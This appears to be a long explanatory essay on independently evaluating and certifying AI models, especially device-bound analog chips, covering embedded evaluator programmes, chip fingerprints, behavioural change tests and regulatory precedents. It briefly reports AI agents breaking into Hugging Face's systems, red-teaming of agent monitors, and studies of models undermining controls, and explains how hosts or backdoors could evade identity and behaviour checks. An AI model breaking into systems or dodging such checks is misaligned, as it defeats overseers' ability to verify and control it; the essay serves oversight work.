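The early visits were short. In March, a METR employee finished a three-week exercise attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis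 to unreliable AI agents.

Anthropic then agreed to a longer arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters reported that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from this access.

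Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may object to them in public without revealing what they hide. Other evaluators have fewer rights, because Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
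| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge publicly |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds architectural details for fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but aims to share them when there is a strong enough reason. Withholding them would matter more for a device-bound model. On an analog chip, the architecture includes the physical circuit, and without a circuit diagram, an evaluator might measure a voltage accurately and have no idea what it represents.

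On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each will examine something different. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's controls, during training or in internal use, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful actions. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

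Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce is taking no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

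Critics objected that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

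Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators themselves confirm many of the restrictions. The newsletter thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. It also quotes three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI, who see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

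### Dependence on the host and repeatable results

An on-site evaluator depends on the host for a desk, a pass, a computer and often an explanation of what the data mean. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard removes some conflicts of interest, but a team that could lose its access may still hesitate to publish a harsh report. Reuters reported that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators.

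Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights in advance and requiring the developer to give reasons when it refuses information. They would let the developer redact sensitive material but leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would state whether the missing material affected the conclusions. These rules would also suit a laboratory with an analog device. If the host barred the evaluator from measuring part of a chip, the evaluator should be able to report that.

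In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and may spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Device-bound models would make staffing even harder, because teams would need people who understand both AI safety and the physics of the chip.

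Repeating on-site work is difficult even when everyone cooperates. A second team would need permission to enter, the same version of the system and the same records. If the system is bound to one device, that device would also have aged, and perhaps learned, since the first visit. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

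Evaluators can preserve some repeatability by publishing their methods, keeping the raw measurements, and depositing a sealed set of test questions with a third party. Two teams could attend the same session and analyse the data separately, which would reveal errors in analysis. This would not show whether the session was typical, so a second team should also test the unit on another date.

### Combining remote tests with visits

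It makes sense to run most behavioural tests remotely, because several teams can then take part and repeat one another's work. A smaller team can visit first to inspect the unit, connect instruments that the evaluator has calibrated, and seal them against tampering. If the unit neither learns nor drifts much, one visit may be enough until someone repairs, moves or recalibrates it.

The visitors can also check the network connection by repeating a random selection of the remote tests on site. If they repeat 299 tests and find no differences beyond the unit's normal variation between runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the remote results would differ on site. This assumes that the host did not know which tests they would repeat and that the unit had not changed in the meantime.

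A remote-only evaluation may be enough to show, for example, that a unit answered certain questions correctly through a particular service. It can't show that the unit has no hidden connection, or that an internal signal reveals when the model is being deceptive. For that, someone independent has to examine the hardware and vouch for the instruments, even if the host then sends the readings to evaluators elsewhere.

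## How can anyone tell that the device in use is the one that passed?

A test result is useful only if the device in service is the one the evaluator tested and still behaves as it did then. A chip's manufacturing flaws can identify it, but retraining doesn't change those flaws, so the evaluator also has to check its behaviour. This requires recording the chip's answers to a set of questions during the original test and comparing them with its later answers. The behaviour check is less certain than the identity check, because an analog device can change slightly without anyone altering it.

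### How a hash answers both questions for a digital model

With a copyable model, anyone who has the deployed weights file can compare its hash with the hash of the file the evaluator tested. If the hashes match, it hardly matters which machine runs the weights.

People who use a model online usually see only its answers, so they cannot make this check. Providers do change what they serve. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of requests to one Claude model. It also cites a provider that redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

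A trusted execution environment could show whether the device in use is the one that passed. This part of a processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what it has loaded, which can include a hash of the model's weights. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that such hardware could also let auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. The hash would have to cover the software and the model's standing instructions too, since a provider can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The signed statement is only as trustworthy as the processor, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering as an open problem.

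A hash does not work for analog weights, because each measurement of a conductance gives a slightly different number and any difference produces an unrelated hash. Evaluators can still hash a device's digital parts, such as its control software and any weights stored as bits.

### Identifying the chip

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose random manufacturing differences serve as a fingerprint. In one common design, an input called a challenge selects two paths that should take a signal equal time to travel. The circuit sends a signal along both and outputs a 1 or a 0, called the response, depending on which path is faster. Tiny manufacturing flaws determine which path is faster, so the response varies from chip to chip.

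*Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) divides the procedure into enrolment and authentication. For an AI device, enrolment should take place during the evaluation, so that the fingerprint belongs to the unit the evaluator tested. The evaluator sends the circuit many challenges and stores the responses in a database that the host cannot read. Months later, the evaluator picks one of those challenges at random, sends it to the device and compares the new response with the old one. Using each challenge only once is safest, because someone who recorded an earlier exchange could replay the response.

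The two responses will rarely match perfectly. *Hybrid Boolean Networks as Physically Unclonable Functions* (2019) measures the difference between two responses A and B of N bits as

$$d(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of bits that differ}}{N}$$

*PUFchain* (2019) states that, ideally, no bits differ between repeated readings of one device and 50 per cent differ between readings of two different devices. In practice, temperature, supply voltage and ageing cause errors. *Halide perovskite memristors as flexible and reconfigurable physical unclonable functions* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of bits changed on one device when researchers varied the temperature and the reading voltage.

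With error rates that low, the evaluator can tolerate many errors from noise. Suppose a response has 256 bits and the evaluator accepts up to 64 mismatches. The right chip would typically have two or three. A different chip would have about 128, and its chance of having 64 or fewer is below one in a thousand trillion, provided the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Attackers don't have to rely on a chance match. *Physical Layer Security* (2020) points out that a PUF contains a hidden random function, which machine learning can in principle learn from examples. An attacker who collected enough challenges and responses could then predict the rest in software. An attacker could also open the chip and measure it, although the halide perovskite researchers expect this would probably destroy the fingerprint.

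A dishonest host could keep the certified device in a back room, forward the identity challenges to it, and have another machine answer customers, without needing to imitate the chip. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to confirm that the identity circuit and the model are on the same chip and that customers' questions go to that chip.

### Why a retrained chip keeps its identity

A PUF normally uses different components from those that hold the learned values, so retraining does not change its responses. A chip could therefore learn something entirely new and still pass every identity check. For example, Renaudineau and colleagues retrained their memristor array from bears to birds. If that chip had included a separate identity circuit, the circuit would have given the same responses before and after.

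An engineer could instead put the fingerprint in components that change when someone writes to them. The halide perovskite researchers did this to make their PUF renewable, and found that rewriting the memristors changed about 40 per cent of the bits. *Tunable stochastic memristors for energy-efficient encryption and computing* presents renewal as an advantage, because the owner can replace a fingerprint that has leaked. If a model's weights sat in the same components, extensive retraining would probably change the fingerprint too. But a small, carefully chosen change might stay within the check's tolerance for noise, and a unit allowed to learn in use would eventually fail the check even if nobody had done anything wrong. It therefore seems better to keep the identity circuit separate and test the behaviour directly.

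### Seals and custody records

Seals show whether someone has opened a device. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that preventing all tampering is unrealistic, so governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it verifies nuclear material. One of the Agency's traditional seals is a small metal cap with random marks on its inner surface. Staff photograph the marks before the seal is used, and an inspector later removes the cap and sends it back to be compared with the photographs. The seal works much like a PUF, but it can be checked only once.

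Seals are easier to defeat than they look. Roger Johnston's *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) reports that the team he led at Los Alamos National Laboratory found ways to defeat more than 200 kinds, often within minutes and with simple tools. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft plan for checking AI data centres under a treaty between rival states, therefore treats seals and PUFs as extra layers of protection. The plan relies mainly on continuously monitoring who enters the building and which machines they touch, and on inspecting randomly chosen equipment.

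A custody record covers the time between these checks. It lists who held the device and where, the number on each seal, and every repair, move and software update. If the record has a two-day gap, a PUF can show that the same chip came back, but not what happened to it in the meantime.

A device that learns from its ordinary inputs can be retrained without opening the case, so an intact seal doesn't rule out this kind of change. If the device has a switch that turns learning off, the evaluator could seal the switch. If the device is allowed to learn, a count of weight changes like the one Kashif and colleagues propose would at least show how much it has changed since the test.

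### Recording a behavioural fingerprint

A behavioural fingerprint is a fixed set of inputs and the answers a unit gave to them when it was certified. The evaluator later repeats the inputs and uses a statistical test to decide whether the answers still come from the same source. Researchers have developed such tests to check whether online providers serve the models they advertise.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two collections of answers by counting the positions at which their words or word parts match. If answers resemble others in their own collection more than those in the other, the two collections probably come from different models. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected alterations such as watermarks or less precise weights 77.4 per cent of the time in the median case. The researchers applied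 it to 31 commercial services in 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The test can also compare a service's answers with its own earlier ones. A device-bound unit needs this version because no second copy exists to supply reference answers.

With well-chosen inputs, the test needs far fewer answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for border inputs, to which the model gives two or more answers about equally often. Even a small change to the weights can make one of those answers more common. The evaluator records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then collects three answers to each at every later check. If the evaluator checked one altered and one unaltered model this way, the altered one would differ more from the recorded answers about 90 per cent of the time. In daily checks of 53 online services over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting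 changes in eight.

The numbers behind a model's answer reveal more than its wording. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, describes a test that sends a service the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it gives for the first piece of the reply. In the laboratory, this test often detected a single step of further training. If an analog device makes its final voltages available, an evaluator could similarly record them along with the answers.

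Detection becomes harder when a host sends only some requests to another machine. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test from *Model Equality Testing* did no better than chance when the provider randomly replaced 20 per cent of the answers. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial resellers, found services whose answers differed from those of the official models. It cautions that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples collected.

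The host must not know which inputs belong to the fingerprint, or it could store the right answers and return them on request. An evaluator could record a large set of inputs and answers in advance and use a different part of it at each check.

### How much change to tolerate

Even an honest analog unit will fail a test that allows no change at all. One of Renaudineau and colleagues' networks lost three percentage points of accuracy in a month, which means that at least 3 per cent of its answers had changed. The evaluator therefore has to choose a tolerance ε and ask whether the distance D between the old behaviour and the new exceeds it:

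$$H_0: D \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1: D > \varepsilon$$

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a test of this form for a regulator that has certified a model and wants to check it again through an online service. They trained a language model further on five sets of ordinary tasks, producing five versions that each wrote more toxic text than the original. With a tight tolerance, the test detected the change in all five versions every time. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached the actual size of each change, and at the widest setting the altered models consistently passed.

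Allowing for more drift in unaltered units can make a fingerprint test miss retraining. Suppose a fingerprint has 1,000 inputs and an unaltered unit changes its answer to 3 per cent of them through noise and drift. If the evaluator raises an alarm at 40 or more changed answers, the chance of a false alarm is less than 5 per cent, and the test would almost always catch retraining that changed another 3 per cent of the answers. But if some unaltered units change as many as 6 per cent of their answers, the evaluator has to raise the threshold to 74 to keep the false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. The test would then catch the retrained unit only about 4 per cent of the time. Using 10,000 inputs would not help, because the retrained unit's total change of 6 per cent is within the tolerance.

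*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such allowances weaken detection on real services. Honest providers configure the same model differently, so the researchers generated answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for all of them. Two older tests calibrated this way never detected a provider that replaced 10 per cent of its answers with those of a substitute model. The researchers' own test, using 200 requests, detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in no more than 6.9 per cent of tests on any of 26 honest services. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the swap, even with 400 requests.

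That test needs a copy of the advertised model to judge each answer, so an evaluator could not use it directly on a device-bound unit. But its method for setting the threshold would still work. Before certifying a unit, the evaluator could run the fingerprint at the highest and lowest permitted temperatures and supply voltages, and base the tolerance on the largest difference in the results. A narrower range of operating conditions would allow a tighter tolerance.

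Border inputs give the earliest warning of a change, but on an analog chip their answers would also be the most affected by a warm room. Answers to inputs with a clear winner are less sensitive, so if they start to change, drift is a less likely explanation. A fingerprint could include both kinds of input, but neither would reliably reveal a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret phrase. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to detect such isolated changes.

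### How often to repeat the test

AI models seem to have no established schedules for retesting, but measuring instruments have long had them. German law requires owners to have most regulated instruments verified again every two years, water meters every six and electronic electricity meters every eight. The period ends early if an instrument exceeds its permitted error, someone changes it in a way that could affect its measurements, or its official mark is missing or illegible. For utility meters, the authorities can extend the period if a random sample of meters of the same kind passes.

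Testing every few years suits instruments that age slowly and predictably. A living-neuron computer, whose cells last about six months, could wear out before its first annual test. If an analog unit's answers change by about 1 per cent a month and the tolerance is 3 per cent, the evaluator should retest it well before the third month.

The interval also determines how long a sudden change can go unnoticed. If the evaluator tests every T days and each test has a probability β of catching the change, the average delay is

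$$T\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A monthly test that detects the change 69 per cent of the time finds it after about 28 days on average. If the detection rate is 7 per cent, the average delay is nearly 14 months. These figures assume that each test has an independent chance of detecting the change, so they are too optimistic if the evaluator keeps asking the same uninformative questions.

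Frequent testing causes false alarms. A daily test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 18 a year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 services every hour for more than four months, so they reported a change only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the service's usual variation. They flagged 37 suspected changes, slightly less than one per service per year, but no provider they contacted confirmed any of them.

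The method compares each day with the day before, which suits abrupt changes but would miss a device that drifts a little every day. An evaluator should also compare the device with its original fingerprint. A short daily check could look for sudden changes, and a longer test every few months could measure the total drift.

### When to test early

Some events should prompt a test even when none is scheduled. Replacing an amplifier changes the hardware that the weights were fitted to, but the unit may still pass its identity check because the PUF is untouched. After a move, a short fingerprint test can show whether the journey or the new surroundings affected the device. A broken seal, a gap in the custody record or a sudden jump in the number of weight changes would also justify a test.

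If a device is deliberately retrained, the evaluator would have to repeat the safety tests and record a new fingerprint. Checking against the old fingerprint would not be enough. Retraining is supposed to change the device's answers, so a mismatch would reveal little, and a match would not show that the new training was harmless.

After an incident, such as a unit helping with a cyberattack, the evaluator should run the fingerprint test before anyone repairs, recalibrates or retrains the device, with learning switched off if possible. If the answers have changed, the cause may be something that happened after certification. If they have not, the unit could probably have done the same thing on the day it passed, which would mean that the original evaluation missed the fault and that other units of the same design may have it too.

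## What could a certificate cover?

A certificate could cover a design, the process that makes and trains the units, or a single unit. For chips programmed from a common file, a regulator could approve the design once and then check production. If units are trained separately, approving the design would leave out much of what each one learned, so a safety certificate needs evidence from the units themselves. Units that keep learning need something closer to a professional licence, with an expiry date and continued supervision.

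### The EU's conformity modules

European product law already separates these kinds of approval. Before a regulated product goes on sale, its manufacturer must show that it meets the legal requirements. Each product law specifies which of a common set of procedures, called "modules", the manufacturer may use to do this. The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) explains these modules. Many involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has judged competent to assess products.

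Module B, or type examination, covers only the design. The notified body examines the technical documents, a specimen "representative of the production envisaged", or both. Another module must follow to show that the products conform to the approved type. Under Module D, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for production. Under Module F, it tests every product or a random sample. Module G, or unit verification, needs no approved type, because the notified body examines every product against the legal requirements. The Commission recommends Module G for complicated, customised products made in very small numbers, such as turbines.

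Under the European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive, for example, a type certificate lasts ten years, and the manufacturer needs further approval for any modification that may affect conformity. Under Module D, assessors visit the factory, return for periodic audits, and may arrive unannounced to test instruments. The manufacturer must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot try several at once and keep the most favourable answer.

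The modules would do different work in the three cases of AI hardware:

| Module | Chips programmed from a common file | Units trained separately | Units that keep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: type examination | Covers the file, the chip design and the permitted deviation from the file | Covers the hardware, training data and training procedure, but not what each unit learned | Also covers the learning rule and any limits on it |
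| D: production quality | Covers programming and factory tests | Covers whether each training run followed the approved procedure | Covers the unit only until it enters service |
| F: product verification | Compares chips with the file | Tests units against agreed limits on behaviour | Gives a result for the date of the test |
| G: unit verification | Rarely worth the cost | Suits small fleets | Suits small fleets, if the certificate expires quickly |

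### Can a separately trained unit conform to a type?

The European Commission points out that type examination saves work. Once a notified body has approved the specimen, it only has to check that later products match. The same approach could save work for chips programmed from a common file. Evaluators could do the expensive safety testing on the file, and a chip would conform if its answers matched the file's on a large enough share of a fixed test set.

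Separately trained units have no such reference. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models from separate training runs often had different weaknesses. A specimen could therefore resist an attack that works on later units, even if the factory followed the approved procedure exactly. A type certificate could still cover features that the units share, such as electrical safety, test points, seals and the lack of a network connection.

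Products can conform to a type even if each one is adjusted individually. Under the Measuring Instruments Directive, instruments should perform reproducibly once properly adjusted, so a factory can set each meter differently as long as they all measure correctly. A regulator could also define an AI type by its behaviour. Any unit whose test results fell within agreed limits would conform, whatever its conductances. Defining a type by behaviour works well for a meter, which measures one quantity with a known right answer. For a general-purpose model, the definition would include only the behaviours that someone had thought to specify, and conforming units could differ in all the others.

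Some modules, including F1, D1 and H, require no type examination. Under Module F1, a notified body tests products directly against the legal requirements, and under Module D1 it approves the production process. These two would suit separately trained units in principle, but the Commission describes them as meant for simple products that do not pose a high risk. Module H covers a quality system for design as well as production, and requires no outside test of each product. For a powerful device-bound model, legislators would probably have to choose Module G or write a new combination, such as type examination for the hardware, process approval for the training, and a test of every trained unit.

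### Aircraft

Aviation regulators use all three kinds of approval together. Under part 21 of the US federal aviation regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for a quality system that can reproduce it, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. An aircraft qualifies for an airworthiness certificate if it conforms to its type design and is in a condition for safe operation. A standard airworthiness certificate has no expiry date, but it remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft, and makes any alterations, according to the rules.

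A manufacturer with a production certificate can normally obtain airworthiness certificates for new aircraft without further proof, although the FAA may still inspect them. A manufacturer with only a type certificate has to flight-test every aircraft and present it for inspection. The regulations therefore require less work on each aircraft when the FAA has approved the production process.

The FAA used to let Boeing employees issue airworthiness certificates on its behalf, but in 2019, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, it decided to issue the certificate for every new aircraft of that model itself. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of problems with production quality, and in 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of the certificates again. A regulator of device-bound AI could likewise start by examining every unit and relax the requirement once the developer had a good record.

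The 737 MAX also shows a limit of inspecting individual units. The flight-control system that contributed to both crashes was part of the design, so an inspector could have confirmed that each aircraft matched its type and still missed the danger. Separately trained AI units would be harder to inspect, because each unit's conductances come from its own training and inspectors would have no equivalent of the engineering drawings used to check aircraft parts.

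### Vaccines

Vaccines vary more than machined parts because manufacturers make many of them with living cells or organisms. Regulators license a vaccine together with its manufacturing process, and many also check batches independently. Article 114 of the EU's Directive 2001/83/EC allows a member state to require samples from each batch before it goes on sale. An official laboratory then has 60 days to examine them. These laboratories review the manufacturer's production records and repeat some of its tests.

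In 1955, the American company Cutter Laboratories distributed polio vaccine that contained live virus, although the batches had passed the required tests. The vaccine caused thousands of infections and killed ten people. A process that worked in other factories had failed in Cutter's, and the tests were not sensitive enough to reveal it. Device-bound AI could have both problems. A licence for the training process would not prove that a particular factory had carried it out properly, and a batch test could miss bad units if it were not sensitive enough.

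Batch release works for vaccines partly because the manufacturer mixes each batch, so its vials are very similar. Separately trained units differ from one another even if the same factory trained them in the same week. Batch release might suit living neurons better before training, when a laboratory could check a few cultures from each preparation. The laboratory would have to work quickly, since a 60-day examination would take up about a third of the cells' six-month life.

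### Licensed professionals

Licensing people is the closest precedent for certifying units that keep learning. Regulators approve the schools, examine each candidate, and continue to supervise those who pass. In the United Kingdom, a new medical graduate normally works for a year under provisional registration before becoming fully registered. Doctors must then renew their licence to practise, usually every five years, with evidence from annual appraisals. European rules normally require airlines to check each pilot's proficiency every six months, and pilots may fly only the aircraft types their ratings cover.

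Regulators expect doctors and pilots to change after their exams, so they limit what each person may do, check them again at intervals, and can suspend their licences. A certificate for a learning AI unit could work the same way. The unit might start with low-risk work that a person reviews, and the regulator could permit more uses as evidence accumulated.

The comparison is weaker for the exam. Examiners have long experience of which human abilities go together, so a fairly short test can support broad conclusions. AI abilities can be much more uneven. McCoy and colleagues' language models, for example, scored almost the same on a standard test but differed enormously on one kind of sentence. An exam for AI units would therefore need to test more abilities separately. Professionals who break the rules also risk their income and reputation, but for an AI unit those risks have to fall on the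 developer or owner.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's definitions are broad enough to include device-bound models, though it was not written for them. It defines a general-purpose AI model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", as reproduced by Springlex. Recital 97 lists a physical copy as one way to supply such a model, though legislators probably meant a storage medium holding the weights. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also accepts that a biological system can count as "machine-based" if it provides computing capacity, so the Act could cover living-neuron computers too.

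The Act does not settle whether 1,000 separately trained units are one model or 1,000. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. On that reading, units that started from a common file and received some fine-tuning would be a single model, while units that each had their own pretraining run would be separate models. Each separate model would need its own documentation, and the most capable would also each need a risk assessment.

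Measuring the size of the training run could also be difficult. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These are arithmetic steps on numbers in a particular digital format, and it is not obvious how to count them in an analog device that adds by combining currents on a wire. An analog model could still fall under the rules, because the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact.

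The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's information is insufficient or if the Office needs to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission may request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (Blue Note Logic, *Power to conduct evaluations*). It could argue that a measuring probe is an appropriate technical means, but a provider could reply that the examples refer only to software.

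The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, refers to on-site inspections by the AI Office when it supervises AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. With some exceptions, the Office supervises a system when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A company that sold a device-bound model as a finished product could therefore face an inspection of the device.

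The Act's conformity assessments apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system. Under another procedure, a notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation. Neither procedure requires testing each unit. A notified body's certificate can last up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system, far longer than a living-neuron computer would survive. High-risk AI in some products follows the procedure in that product's law, such as EU lift law, which allows unit verification.

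Under Article 43, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. The developer of a learning device might set a maximum weight-change ratio or a limit on drift in the unit's behavioural fingerprint. However, a unit could learn something dangerous without exceeding either limit, so a notified body would need to check what kinds of change the limits allow, as well as how much.

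The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI gives providers more time to prepare, citing delays in producing standards and setting up national assessment arrangements. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The Omnibus also lets notified bodies for some of those products assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. These bodies may be better prepared than software auditors to examine a physical device.

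### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois requires an audit of the developer's process. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier model developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Some of the Act's other duties, such as reporting safety incidents, also apply to developers with less revenue.

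The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. These rules cover how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before release, and protects unreleased weights. The auditor also assesses internal controls, but the Act does not require new tests of any model. A company could therefore receive a good audit report even if no outsider had examined a particular device.

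As in the EU, the definitions fit digital models better. The Act defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter", while a conductance is a physical property with a measurable value. A court might still treat conductances as model weights. This matters because unauthorised changes to model weights can count as a safety incident if they lead to injury.

The Illinois threshold could miss a large fleet. If a developer trains 1,000 units from scratch, each using the equivalent of 5 × 10²³ operations, the total is five times the threshold, but each model uses only 1/200 of it. If each unit did exceed the threshold, the developer might have to publish a separate transparency report for every one, since the Act requires a report before or at the release of a new frontier model.

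### Assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose going further than a yearly check of compliance. Their paper, which comes from AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion:

| Level | Duration | Basis for the conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks | Tests of one system, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
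| AAL-2 | Months | Direct evidence, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access and continuous monitoring across the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Checks designed to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers describe the costs as very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to become achievable during the year, and judged the two higher levels not yet feasible.

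Some researchers want audits to assess the organisation as well as its models, because a company can cause harm through poor security or a system it never releases. This would matter for device-bound AI too, because even a completely accurate certificate for one unit would not reveal that the developer had another, more dangerous unit in its laboratory.

A certificate would have to state its scope alongside its assurance level. An AAL-2 audit might give good evidence that a developer had trained every unit by the approved procedure, but little evidence about how any one unit behaves. A three-week AAL-1 test of a single unit would give good evidence about that unit's behaviour, but little about how the others were trained. At AAL-2, auditors also confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. For a physical device, they would have to check both its identity and its behaviour. AAL-4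 includes destructive testing of hardware for signs of tampering, which could destroy much of a small fleet.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that a certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one changes. For a device, the list could include the serial number, control software, operating temperature and whether learning is switched on.

### Process or unit?

Certifying the process scales well because one audit can cover thousands of units. Auditors can also find problems that are hard to detect from a unit's answers, such as dangerous material in the training data or a training run that nobody logged properly. But even a well-run process can produce a bad unit by chance. Testing and certifying each unit can catch such faults, though the test may miss some.

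A simple calculation shows how the two could support each other. Let p be the share of bad units that a process produces, and s the probability that a test catches a bad one. If the test never fails a sound unit, the probability that a unit is bad despite passing is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Suppose a certified process produces 1 per cent bad units, so a buyer has a 1 per cent chance of receiving one if the units aren't tested. If a poorly controlled process produces 20 per cent bad units and a test catches 90 per cent of them, about 2.4 per cent of the units that pass are still bad. With the same test, about 0.1 per cent of the passing units from the certified process are bad. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. A process audit alone could not supply them, because someone has to test units to find out how often a process goes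 wrong.

Process certification is also vulnerable to fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. An independent test of implants taken at random from the factory would have been more likely to expose the fraud. The developer of an AI unit could similarly keep excellent records of an approved training procedure while using a different one.

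The main objection to unit certification is its cost. If each of N units needs a test that costs c and remains valid for T years, the yearly cost is

$$\frac{Nc}{T}$$

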